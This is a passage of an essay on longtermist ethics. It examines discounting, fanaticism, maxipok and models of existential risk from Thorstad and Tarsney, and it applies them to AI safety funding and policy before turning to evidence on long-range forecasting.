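Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument would fail if a death mattered even modestly less for each year before it happens. Economists call this a positive rate of pure time preference, which gives a later death less weight solely because of its date. It differs from the ordinary reasons for valuing later benefits less, such as the likelihood that future people will be richer or the chance that no one will be alive to benefit.

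A discount rate of 1% a year compounds, so one death today outweighs four sextillion deaths 5,000 years from now. If 100 million people are born every year for ever, together they count for only about as much as ten billion people today. On Greaves and MacAskill's AI figures, $100 would then do as much good as saving 0.01 lives, less than half of what it would do if spent on bednets.

They reply that nearly all moral philosophers reject pure time preference. Economists are more divided. In a survey of academic economists who specialise in discounting, 38% agreed that the rate of pure time preference should be zero. The best reason for a zero rate is that a positive rate makes the same harm count for less just because it happens later. Suppose a company buries a poison that will leak in 300 years and kill a village. At a rate of 1% a year, those deaths would count for about a twentieth of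 what they would count for today, and it's hard to see why they should. People who find a zero rate too demanding usually think that we owe more to those around us, but that view doesn't require later centuries to count for less and less.

### People who may never exist

All three extinction estimates count the absence of future people as a loss. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the trillions who would have come later never exist, so it is not worse for them. Someone who holds such a view can accept every number in the table and still deny that preventing extinction is as good as saving that many lives.

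Greaves and MacAskill answer that there are ways to affect the far future besides preventing extinction. If an AI takes over, or a dictator uses AI to make his rule permanent, a huge population may still exist, and the question is how well its members will live. Improving those lives is good on most theories, and it is good even if the future is likely to contain more suffering than happiness, in which case preventing extinction might be a mistake.

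This reply still faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A different AI policy would lead to different people being alive in a few centuries, so the policy that produces the better future wouldn't make anyone in that future better off, since without it they would never have existed. On some person-affecting views, we can't compare two futures with different people in them. Greaves and MacAskill reject those views as implausible and favour "wide" ones, which pair up members of the two populations and compare how well off the two people in each pair are. If ten billion people live happily in one future and ten billion different people live miserably in another, a wide view lets us judge the first better.

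The wide view still supports the argument about AI, but not the figure of 100 lives. That figure covers every AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, including those after which nobody exists. A person-affecting theorist can count only the catastrophes after which many conscious beings live worse lives than others would have lived, so she needs to know whether the AIs that take over would be conscious. If they would not be, then on her view an AI takeover that killed everyone would be bad only for the people it killed.

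### From the best option to the required one

Greaves and MacAskill base their claim about duty on what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. They argue that when an enormous amount of good is at stake, the personal cost is comparatively small and no serious moral rule forbids it, we ought to choose one of the best options. They think that decisions about careers and charitable spending today meet these conditions. They also say that even people who don't judge acts only by their consequences usually accept that high stakes can override minor rules. For example, most of us reject Kant's view that it is wrong to lie even to save a friend's life, and many people accept that in wartime they may have to give up luxuries or risk their lives.

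Greaves and MacAskill don't intend the argument to excuse atrocities. They ask whether the Terror could have been right if the French Revolution led to a more democratic world, and they answer no, because a ban on something as serious as mass killing may hold whatever the stakes, and because France could have become a democracy without the guillotine.

A more ordinary objection is that we have special duties to people alive now. If this means that their lives count for more by some fixed multiple, the objection changes little. AI safety beats bednets by a factor of 4,000 on the lowest population estimate, so a present life would have to count for more than 4,000 times as much as a future one to reverse the result. On the main estimate, it would have to count for more than 40 trillion times as much.

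But special duties often don't work like multiples. A lifeguard who has agreed to watch a beach shouldn't leave a drowning swimmer to raise money for lifeguards in the next century, even if the money would save more people. This matters little to someone choosing between charities, who has usually promised nothing to either group of beneficiaries, but it matters more to a government, which has taken money from its present citizens and owes them things in return. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if morality can demand only so much of a society, we are nowhere near that limit and ought to do much more for the far future. That seems right, but a government could do much more for the far future without putting it first.

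Another objection is that tiny benefits to many people don't add up to a duty. A $100 gift to AI safety reduces each future person's risk by about one in a trillion, and none of them could complain much if the donor had bought bednets instead. Greaves and MacAskill compare the donor to a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. His service would have made almost no difference to any other individual's prospects, yet many people think he had a duty to serve. The most natural explanation is that so much was at stake altogether. They admit that the example may differ importantly, because the Briton isn't passing up a chance to save many identified people. Buying bednets doesn't save identified people either, though it reduces each child's risk of dying by far more than one in a trillion.

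Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, uses the non-identity problem to challenge the step from value to duty. Even if a future of happy people is better than one of different, miserable people, it might not follow that we owe it to anyone to bring about the better one. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this argument would also remove much of the duty to limit climate change, since most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, whose identities depend on the policies we choose. This is a serious problem for the critic, who could reduce it by basing the climate duty on, for example, a rule against causing pollution that harms whoever comes later. A similar rule would bind a company that builds dangerous AI, but would give a bystander much less reason to pay for safety research.

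### When a tiny chance decides

Suppose a rescuer can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the certain option. But if she takes it, she will almost certainly save nobody, and the 1,000 people will die. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always requires giving up a sure benefit for a tiny enough chance of a great enough one. Greaves and MacAskill regard dependence on such a theory as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

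She can avoid this gamble fairly easily by holding that additional lives add less and less value. If the value of saving *N* people is *N*^0.7, then saving a million is about 126 times as good as saving a thousand, instead of a thousand times as good. The sure thing then has a value of 126 and the gamble about 4. But if the prize rises to 200 quintillion lives, the gamble again has the higher value. To refuse every gamble of this kind, whatever the prize, she needs something more drastic, such as an upper limit on value or a rule that ignores all sufficiently small probabilities.

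The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show what a refusal of this kind implies. Imagine a series of gambles that starts with saving 1,000 people for certain. Each gamble is 1% less likely to succeed than the one before, but would save ten times as many people. After 2,750 steps, the chance of success is below one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the last, and "better than" carries along the series, the final gamble is better than the sure thing. To deny this, someone has to hold that at some step, perhaps where the chance falls from 50% to 49.5%, no increase in the number saved could make up for the lower chance, a view Beckstead and Thomas call timidity.

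Someone might object that the prizes in the series soon become unrealistically large. After 42 steps, the prize is 10^45 lives, as many as in the largest future that Greaves and MacAskill consider, and the chance of success is still 66%. In a universe with limited resources, a rescuer could perhaps be timid only about prizes too large for anyone to offer. But then she has no reason to turn down the original gamble, because its prize of a quintillion lives is well within what is possible.

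*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes further problems with rejecting fanaticism. Suppose someone ignores any chance below one in a million. A gamble just above that line could be worth almost any sacrifice, while one just below it would be worth nothing, even if the difference were too small to measure. If she instead puts an upper limit on value, the worth of saving more people depends on how close the world already is to the limit. She would have to ask how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt before deciding whom to rescue today, although she can't affect those past lives. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must often refuse to rank two gambles the way they know they would if they learned more. He finds fanaticism highly plausible compared with these consequences.

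Permissivism is a position between these two. According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he recommends it to people who dislike fanaticism. On this view, some pairs of options have no ranking, so the rescuer may choose either. That fits the common intuition that it is at least permissible to save the 1,000. It would also weaken strong longtermism wherever the case for it depends on tiny probabilities, because putting the far future first would be allowed but not required.

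Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities in their argument aren't especially small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. By their estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is ten times as high. They are less confident about individuals, since $10,000 buys only a one-in-ten-billion chance. But this difference is a problem for anyone who ignores small probabilities. Under a rule that ignored chances below one in a billion, a government should spend the $1 billion, but 100,000 donors with $10,000 each should keep their money, even though their combined donations would have the same effect.

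They tentatively conclude that fanaticism doesn't defeat the argument. But they name it as one of the argument's three weakest points, along with the cost-effectiveness figures and cluelessness, which means having conflicting reasons about an action's total effects and no principled way to weigh them.

### Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

People who put the far future first still disagree about what to do for it. Bostrom wrote in "Astronomical Waste" that for utilitarians who count all lives equally, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He later offered maxipok, which means maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, as a rule of thumb for anyone pursuing the impartial good.

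MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that following Maxipok can lead people to do harm. They imagine a world in which terrorists can make viruses that would kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, so following Maxipok would mean choosing it, even though it would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, and would make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable.

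They divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The action *x* changes these from their baseline values *P_b* and *K_b* to *P_x* and *K_x*. If a catastrophe leaves the future with no value, the total change is

(*P_x* − *P_b*)*K_b* + *P_x*(*K_x* − *K_b*).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if catastrophe is avoided. For the world government, with *K_b* set at 100, the first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, a net loss of four points. The government would be worth having only if it removed more than a 5% risk of catastrophe.

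Maxipok includes only the first term. Ignoring the second would be safe if it were always small. MacAskill and Assadi say this would follow, on fairly uncontroversial assumptions, from a claim they call Dichotomy, which holds that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can move them into the range between. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

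One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually reach a near-ideal state. The earlier objection to moral convergence, that those in power can choose not to reflect, applies here too. MacAskill and Assadi add that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care.

Another defence of maxipok puts an upper limit on value, as some people do to avoid fanaticism. Suppose a hundred billion people live freely and happily on a restored Earth. Few of us would risk a 99.9% chance of extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better, so perhaps that world is already close to the best possible. But badness doesn't seem to have a limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, futures won't cluster around two values, because terrible ones can always be worse. And since there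 are about 10^22 star systems within reach, even a tiny chance that somebody fills them with suffering could make human survival bad in expectation, which maxipok's defenders would hardly want to accept.

A third defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, so a civilisation that misses it achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They mention Dostoevsky, who said that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic seizures. But they suspect that most people would prefer ten years as good as their best moments to a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. If so, we currently value the best possible experience at less than a thousand times the best we have known, though our preferences may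 be a poor guide to what other kinds of mind could feel.

Their best objection applies even if the best uses of resources are that good. Different groups may divide up the stars, and only some of them may use their share well. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%, and that groups that use resources ideally will control 30% of them, while everyone else produces nothing of value. Raising the ideal groups' share to 31% is worth 0.9% of the best possible future. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 0.3%, a third as much. These figures don't show which change would be easier to make, and a defender of maxipok might reasonably think that we know more about preventing disasters than about getting resources to the groups that would use them well.

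MacAskill and Assadi also appeal to uncertainty. Someone who isn't sure whether futures fall into two groups should average over the possibilities, and the average will usually put plenty of probability between the two groups. They consider the reply that more is at stake if the best uses of resources are thousands of times better, so that possibility should dominate the average. They object that the same reasoning would give even more weight to a theory on which the best uses are a hundred thousand times better, then ten billion times better, and so on without end. This is slightly awkward for MacAskill, who concluded with Greaves that fanaticism probably doesn't defeat strong longtermism. He can respond that the cases differ because expected value here seems to grow without limit and so gives no usable answer.

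A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that *Against Maxipok*, a short version of the paper posted there, conflates a strict claim about which actions are best with a rule of thumb. Maxipok could be false as a strict claim and still be a good rule of thumb, much as "save for retirement" is good advice that some people should ignore. The world-government example shows that the strict claim can fail, but to show that the rule of thumb is bad, MacAskill and Assadi would have to show that such conflicts are common among the choices people actually face.

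### What the two views imply for AI

Such conflicts seem fairly likely in AI policy. Suppose that moving all advanced AI development into one well-guarded government project would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but would leave that government in permanent control. Under Maxipok, the project is worth doing unless permanent control would destroy most of humanity's potential. Under MacAskill and Assadi's formula, it does more harm than good if it makes surviving futures more than about 2.2% worse. It would be hard to show that a permanent monopoly on power would make them worse by less than that.

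Someone who follows maxipok will therefore focus on preventing AI takeover, AI-made weapons and permanent tyranny. MacAskill and Assadi would keep much of that work but add anything that could change the expected value of civilisation by at least one part in a thousand. Their additions include the legal rights of digital beings, the rules for dividing resources in space, and whether one company or country controls the institutions that govern AGI. They also suggest that major treaties should expire unless governments renew them, so that early mistakes don't become permanent by default.

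The two approaches often recommend the same thing. An international agreement that slowed the development of AGI could give safety researchers more time and give everyone else longer to decide what kind of world they want. A race between companies to build AGI first would be bad on both counts.

MacAskill and Assadi disagree more sharply with the view that every effect except the end of civilisation eventually fades. They point out that people who hold this view shouldn't follow maxipok either. An AI takeover wouldn't leave the future empty, so these people would have no long-run reason to work on AI alignment, which Ord ranks above every other way of reducing existential risk.

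Whichever rule people adopt, they still have to find out which policies would make catastrophe less likely. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* objected that we don't know whether to slow AI development or to continue and hope to solve alignment before someone reckless builds a dangerous system. If we can't tell which reduces the risk, we can't use maxipok to make the most important decision in AI policy. MacAskill and Assadi's broader aim doesn't settle it either, because the same decision also affects who will hold power afterwards.

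## How much of an action's effect survives

A policy that lowers the risk of extinction this century may still do little for the distant future, because another danger may cause extinction in the next century. In that case, the policy's value depends on how much extra time it gives humanity. The number of people who might live in the distant future doesn't determine that value, because trillions of them could exist only if humanity also survived every later danger.

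### If the risk never falls

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, works through the arithmetic in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. The model has three assumptions: every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, the chance of extinction is the same *r* in every century, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is then (1 − *r*)^*i*, and the expected value of the future is

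*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries' value. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing any later risk. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the centuries after it, which add up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

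*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

If *r* is 20% and *f* is 10%, the risk falls from 20% to 18%. Surviving this century brings an expected five centuries of value, so the gain is 0.02 × 5*v*, or a tenth of a century's value. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only one century's value.

The risk *r* drops out of the answer because its two effects cancel. When the risk is higher, a 10% cut prevents more extinctions, but each one it prevents saves a shorter future. A higher estimate of the risk is therefore no reason to value a given fractional cut more. For cuts of the same absolute size, the value is lower when the risk is higher. Going from 2% to 1% gains half a century's value, while going from 20% to 19% gains a twentieth of a century's value.

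A twentieth of a century's value is still a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that $100 spent on AI safety reduces the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion, which saves an expected 100 lives if 100 trillion people are still to come. If the risk is a constant 20% per century and each century has ten billion people, surviving this century is worth only 50 billion lives, so the same $100 saves an expected 0.05 lives. That is 2,000 times fewer than they calculated, but twice as many as $100 spent on bednets would save. Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but he allows that it may still be worth paying for.

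He also tries more favorable assumptions. If the *n*th century from now is *n* times as valuable as this one, the 10% cut gains half of this century's value. If it is *n*² times as valuable, the cut gains 4.5 times this century's value, and if *n*³, about 60 times. Growth adds much more when the risk is low. At a risk of 0.2% a century, *n*³ growth would make the cut worth about 75 million times this century's value. He also considers an act that reduces the risk by 10% in every future century, perhaps by founding an institution that never closes. At the original risk and with no growth, this gains only five-ninths of this century's value, because the future remains short.

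### If the danger passes

Suppose instead that the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. The 10% cut still adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, but survivors can expect 10,000 centuries instead of five. The gain is 0.02 × 10,000*v*, or 200 centuries' value, which is 2,000 times as large as before even though the act and the present danger are the same.

The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. For the gain to be astronomical, the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk has to be tiny. If the period lasts *N* centuries and the risk afterwards is *q*, the gain is

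*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

The table shows how many centuries' worth of value a 10% cut in this century's risk adds when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
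| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend, so should do almost anything to survive until then. The other faces that risk for a year, so she might as well enjoy the time she has left.

Someone who maximises expected value can give weight to the time of perils hypothesis without believing it. If she gives a 10% chance to the version in which the cut is worth 200 centuries and a 90% chance to constant risk, the cut is worth about 20 centuries' value to her. At a 1% chance, it is still worth about two. She would therefore have to think the hypothesis very unlikely before the figure fell back to around a tenth of a century, its value under constant risk.

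### Reasons to expect safety

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. If wisdom catches up, the danger may end. Ord suggests that humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individual people don't improve much.

Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large fall in risk. A government with 5% of the world's people would have only 20 times as many to protect if it governed everyone, and China and India each have more than 15% already. Even a 20-fold increase is much less than the 2,000-fold fall from 20% to 0.01%. But this comparison leaves out that a single world government would also have no rival to fight a nuclear war with or to race against in building AI.

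The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more precisely that people should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because an extra television or holiday matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his model, existential risk first rises with economic growth and then falls towards zero, as some kinds of pollution are thought to do. One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post that sets out Thorstad's argument, suspected that this result depends mostly on assuming that safety research lowers risk at a fast exponential rate.

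Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists fear new technology, which safety research also uses and produces. For example, a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. He adds that Aschenbrenner's result assumes societies spend the best possible amount on safety. In practice, each country would rather leave the expense to the others.

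Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes this century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. A small Mars colony would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence that already controlled the Earth. The 0.01% assumption is also demanding, because natural risk alone is already that high on Ord's estimate. Human-made risk would have to disappear unless natural risk also fell.

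New inventions may bring new dangers. Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined the existential risks that most worry people now. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast, Thorstad said that the time of perils is among the very speculative ideas for which he sees too little evidence.

### Would aligned AI end the danger?

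One argument for the time of perils, suggested by Bostrom and others, is that advanced AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Thorstad sets this argument aside in *High risk, low reward* as too complicated to settle in that paper.

This argument has an advantage over the others because it can explain both why the danger might end soon and why the risk might fall so far. Superintelligence might arrive this century, whereas wisdom could take millennia to grow. If a superintelligence did what people wanted, it could do centuries of vaccine research in a few years and monitor every laboratory able to make a deadly virus.

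However, alignment alone wouldn't make the world safe. An AI that obeys a general will help him design weapons if he asks for them. If ten rival states each had an aligned superintelligence, they might be no safer from one another than they are now, and might be able to do much more damage. Getting the risk down to 0.01% a century would require either one dominant power or a lasting agreement among all of them. If that arrangement had a 1% chance per century of collapsing into extinction, the original 10% cut would be worth two centuries' value instead of 200. If a single power kept everyone safe but made every later century half as good, the gain would fall from 200 to about 100.

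If AI is both the main danger and the means of ending it, delaying AI also prolongs the danger. Suppose a pause halves the risk per century, from 20% to 10%, but makes the dangerous period last two centuries instead of one. The chance of getting through it rises only from 80% to 81%. To help much, a pause would have to do more than this, perhaps by giving researchers time to solve alignment, or governments time to reach an agreement that made the eventual arrival of superintelligence much safer.

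The AI argument is therefore the most promising argument for the time of perils, but it depends on a lasting political settlement as well as a technical success. A 10% chance of both would be enough to make the expected gain large, but nobody has a good way to estimate it.

### When an effect gets cancelled

The models discussed so far apply to extinction, but Christian Tarsney's model covers any attempt to put the world into a better state and keep it there. The attempt makes a difference only while the world stays in that state and would otherwise have stayed out of it. If a country passes a law on AI audits in 2027 that it would have passed anyway in 2031, passing it early makes a difference for four years, even if the law stays in force for centuries.

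Tarsney uses the term "exogenous nullifying event" for anything unrelated to the original act that ends the difference it makes. Suppose a research grant prevents human extinction. A war might still destroy civilisation later, or, if humans had died out, another species might have built a civilisation in their place. After either event, it no longer matters whether the grant succeeded. If such events happen at a yearly rate *λ*, the chance that the grant still makes a difference after *t* years is e^(−*λt*).

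He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent extinction would raise the chance that civilisation exists in 1,000 years by two in 100 trillion. To get that number, he assumes that humanity could improve its chances by at least one percentage point if it spent all its working hours for 1,000 years on survival. He then calculates that $1 million buys about two trillionths of those hours. He thinks the resulting probability is almost certainly far too low, but uses it to make the test hard for longtermists.

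If civilisation stays on Earth at about its present size, it produces six billion years of healthy life each year. The grant is then worth 0.00012 years of healthy life for every year that its effect lasts. To match the health programmes, the effect has to last about 83 million years on average, so events that cancel it must happen fewer than 0.000000012 times a year. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth more often than that.

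The threshold is much easier to meet if civilisation spreads through space. Tarsney assumes that expansion begins in 1,000 years and proceeds at a tenth of the speed of light, and that the average star supports 300 million people. Under these assumptions, the grant beats the health programmes if the rate of cancelling events, *λ*, is below about 0.000135 a year, or one every 7,400 years. The volume of settled space grows with the cube of time, and the integral of *t*³e^(−*λt*) over all future time is 6/*λ*⁴, so making cancelling events ten times rarer can make the grant up to 10,000 times more valuable.

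If extinction is the only kind of cancelling event, these thresholds can be compared with Thorstad's figures. A constant risk of 20% a century is about 0.0022 a year, which is too high for the grant to be worth more than the health programmes, whether civilisation expands or stays on Earth. A risk of 0.01% a century is about 0.000001 a year. At that rate, the grant is worth 47 million times as much as the health programmes if civilisation expands, but only about 1% as much if it stays on Earth. Tarsney's rate applies only from 1,000 years after the grant, and any time of perils may be over by then.

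The results also depend heavily on what $1 million can achieve. If it lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and life on Earth becomes a hundred times as valuable as it is now, the grant is the better choice at any annual rate below 0.006. It would therefore be the better choice under a constant 20% risk per century, even without space settlement.

### Why small probabilities decide the result

Nobody knows the true rate, so Tarsney asks how likely a reasonable person must consider favourable possibilities to be. He suggests at least a one-in-1,000 chance that civilisation will expand through space if it survives the next 1,000 years. If it does expand, he suggests at least a one-in-1,000 chance that cancelling events happen no more than once in a million years. The chance that both conditions are met is one in a million. If they are, the grant is worth 47 million times as much as the health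 programmes, so this possibility alone makes it worth 47 times as much in expectation.

He then adds small chances that ships could travel at 80% of the speed of light and that each star could power an enormous number of happy simulated minds. This raises the grant's expected value to more than 100 billion times that of the health programmes. The result holds under nearly any doubts about the future, provided that the best cases are given some chance and their value is multiplied by that chance.

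A person who follows this reasoning will almost certainly achieve nothing for the distant future. Even in the simpler calculation, the relevant kind of future has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, and the grant has a two-in-100-trillion chance of making a difference to it, for a combined chance of two in 100 quintillion. Tarsney accepts that on some plausible views, the grant's whole advantage may come from chances this small, so his conclusion is open to the charge of fanaticism. On more optimistic views, the relevant chance might be one in 100 million or higher. A reviewer of his paper thought the chances of very fast travel and star-powered minds might be as low as 10^−1000, which would make these possibilities irrelevant. Tarsney calls this overconfident but admits he can't prove it.

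He concludes that the difficulty of making a lasting difference is a serious problem for longtermism but not a fatal one. It also affects which long-term projects are best. He expects work against extinction to do better than attempts to change institutions or values, because later generations can more easily undo such a change, or make it themselves if nobody makes it now. Unless effects are extraordinarily persistent, most of the benefit comes fairly early. If cancelling events occur at a rate of one every 100,000 years, 99% of the benefit arrives within about a million years.

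### How many decisions depend on the far future

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad gives three reasons to think that few decisions have long-run effects large and predictable enough to outweigh short-run effects. He looks for decisions in which the best option is also close to the best for the distant future and has expected long-run benefits larger than the short-run effects of any alternative.

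Long-run effects usually become much less likely as their size increases. Economists found no significant difference in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam half a century after the American bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some events do seem to have had lasting effects. The African slave trade, whose immediate harm was also enormous, may have reduced trust and incomes in the regions it hit hardest, though researchers dispute many findings of this kind. This evidence is a weaker guide to AI catastrophe than to ordinary policy, because comparisons between regions can't reveal effects that reach the whole world equally, and human extinction can't be studied after it happens.

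Possible good and bad effects also tend to cancel in a forecast, which Thorstad calls "washing out". This can happen even if the real effect never fades. A careless driver might run over the future founder of a world government or the founder's chief opponent. If we have almost no evidence about which is more likely, the expected long-run effect is close to zero.

Finally, people can choose only from the options they know about. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness on particular days would put the world on a much better path, but a donor with $5,000 to spend on preventing blindness could not find them.

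Thorstad accepts at least one plausible exception. Starting in the 1990s, the US government funded the Space Guard Survey, which found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. Thorstad supposes that such an asteroid hits the Earth once every 6,000 centuries, and that an undetected impact has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If ten trillion people are still to come, he puts the cost at about $7 for each future life saved. That figure leaves out the one-in-6,000 chance of an impact. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000, more than it costs to save a life with bednets. But with 10^18 future people the cost falls to 42 cents, so the survey is still an exception for someone who expects a very large future population.

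A reply in the forum thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* argues that the long run dominates every decision about where to give a dollar, because the donor can give it to a group that works on asteroids. One such option is enough, however many others have no lasting effects. Thorstad's earlier version of *The scope of longtermism* largely agrees about donors who are willing to support any cause, but denies that the same reasoning applies to someone who has to choose between two malaria programmes.

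Most decisions about AI are more like the choice between malaria programmes. A school that picks one AI tutor over another will probably replace it within a few years, and hardly anyone could say which choice would be better for the year 7000. The most likely exceptions are decisions that could directly cause or prevent something permanent, such as whether a company should release a system that might be able to take over the world. In those cases, the fading of most effects is a poor objection to considering the long run, because human extinction would be permanent.

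The worry about cancellation is more serious for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and detecting one doesn't make an impact more likely. We have no record of past AI takeovers from which to estimate a rate, and research that makes AI more reliable may also make it more profitable and speed up its development. The best safety measure may also be one that nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill would fund research to find it, but Thorstad thinks such research works best when a few hours of reading would reveal the missing option.

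A donor who finds the asteroid case convincing therefore has a reason to fund telescopes, but needs separate evidence before giving the money to AI safety instead. Rare exceptions can still matter enormously. If releasing one AI system would put everyone's survival at risk, long-run effects could reasonably dominate a company's decision about whether to release it, even if they made no difference to anything else the company decided that year.

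## What can be known about distant consequences

A company that wants to account for the long-run effects of releasing an AI system first has to predict them. The best evidence of how well people predict the distant future comes from long-range forecasts whose target dates have passed.

### Old forecasts and how they turned out

Arguments about long-range forecasting usually rely on anecdotes, with optimists citing old predictions that came true and pessimists citing ones that failed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) instead looked for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He also paid the team behind one of the more transparent studies to do a follow-up, but he found it hard to learn much from any of the studies.

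Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check (it reached about 370). But scoring a 1964 prediction of "high-IQ machines" by 2000 requires deciding whether the phrase covers a program that does well on IQ tests and can do nothing else. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes it hard to tell how well they judged their own knowledge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time was overconfident if she gave each one a 90% chance, but not if she gave each one 50%.

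Most of the studies also didn't compare the forecasters with a simple baseline method, so their results don't distinguish hard forecasts from easy ones. Fye and colleagues, the team Muehlhauser hired, had concluded in 2013 that long-term forecasts succeed less often than random guesses, but he doesn't find their model of random guessing convincing.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking people for numerical probabilities of precisely defined events. Many of his 25-year forecasts did not come due until 2022, after Muehlhauser wrote. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) has since scored two sets of them. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, including India, Iran and Sweden, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years.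 In 1997, 34 people did the same for a similar list and estimated the chances of 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four of the first group and 11 of the second had studied nuclear weapons professionally, and nine of the second group were specialists on borders.

The researchers chose these subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance", because borders and nuclear status change slowly. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions ended in a change. Each forecast received a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

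| Question | Always predict no change | Actual frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

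The "actual frequency" method assigns every case the same probability, the true overall rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists had about half the squared error of this method. They gave an average probability of 72% to changes that happened and 9% to changes that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. Specialists had no advantage on borders. The 25-year forecasts overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about six percentage points on average and underestimated border changes by about three.

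*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that the nuclear specialists' advantage grew as forecasts looked further ahead. Given one country that went nuclear within 25 years and one that didn't, the specialists' forecasts would rank the two correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the generalists.

This is evidence that some people can foresee some things 25 years ahead. But the samples were small, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and they could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also say that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history.

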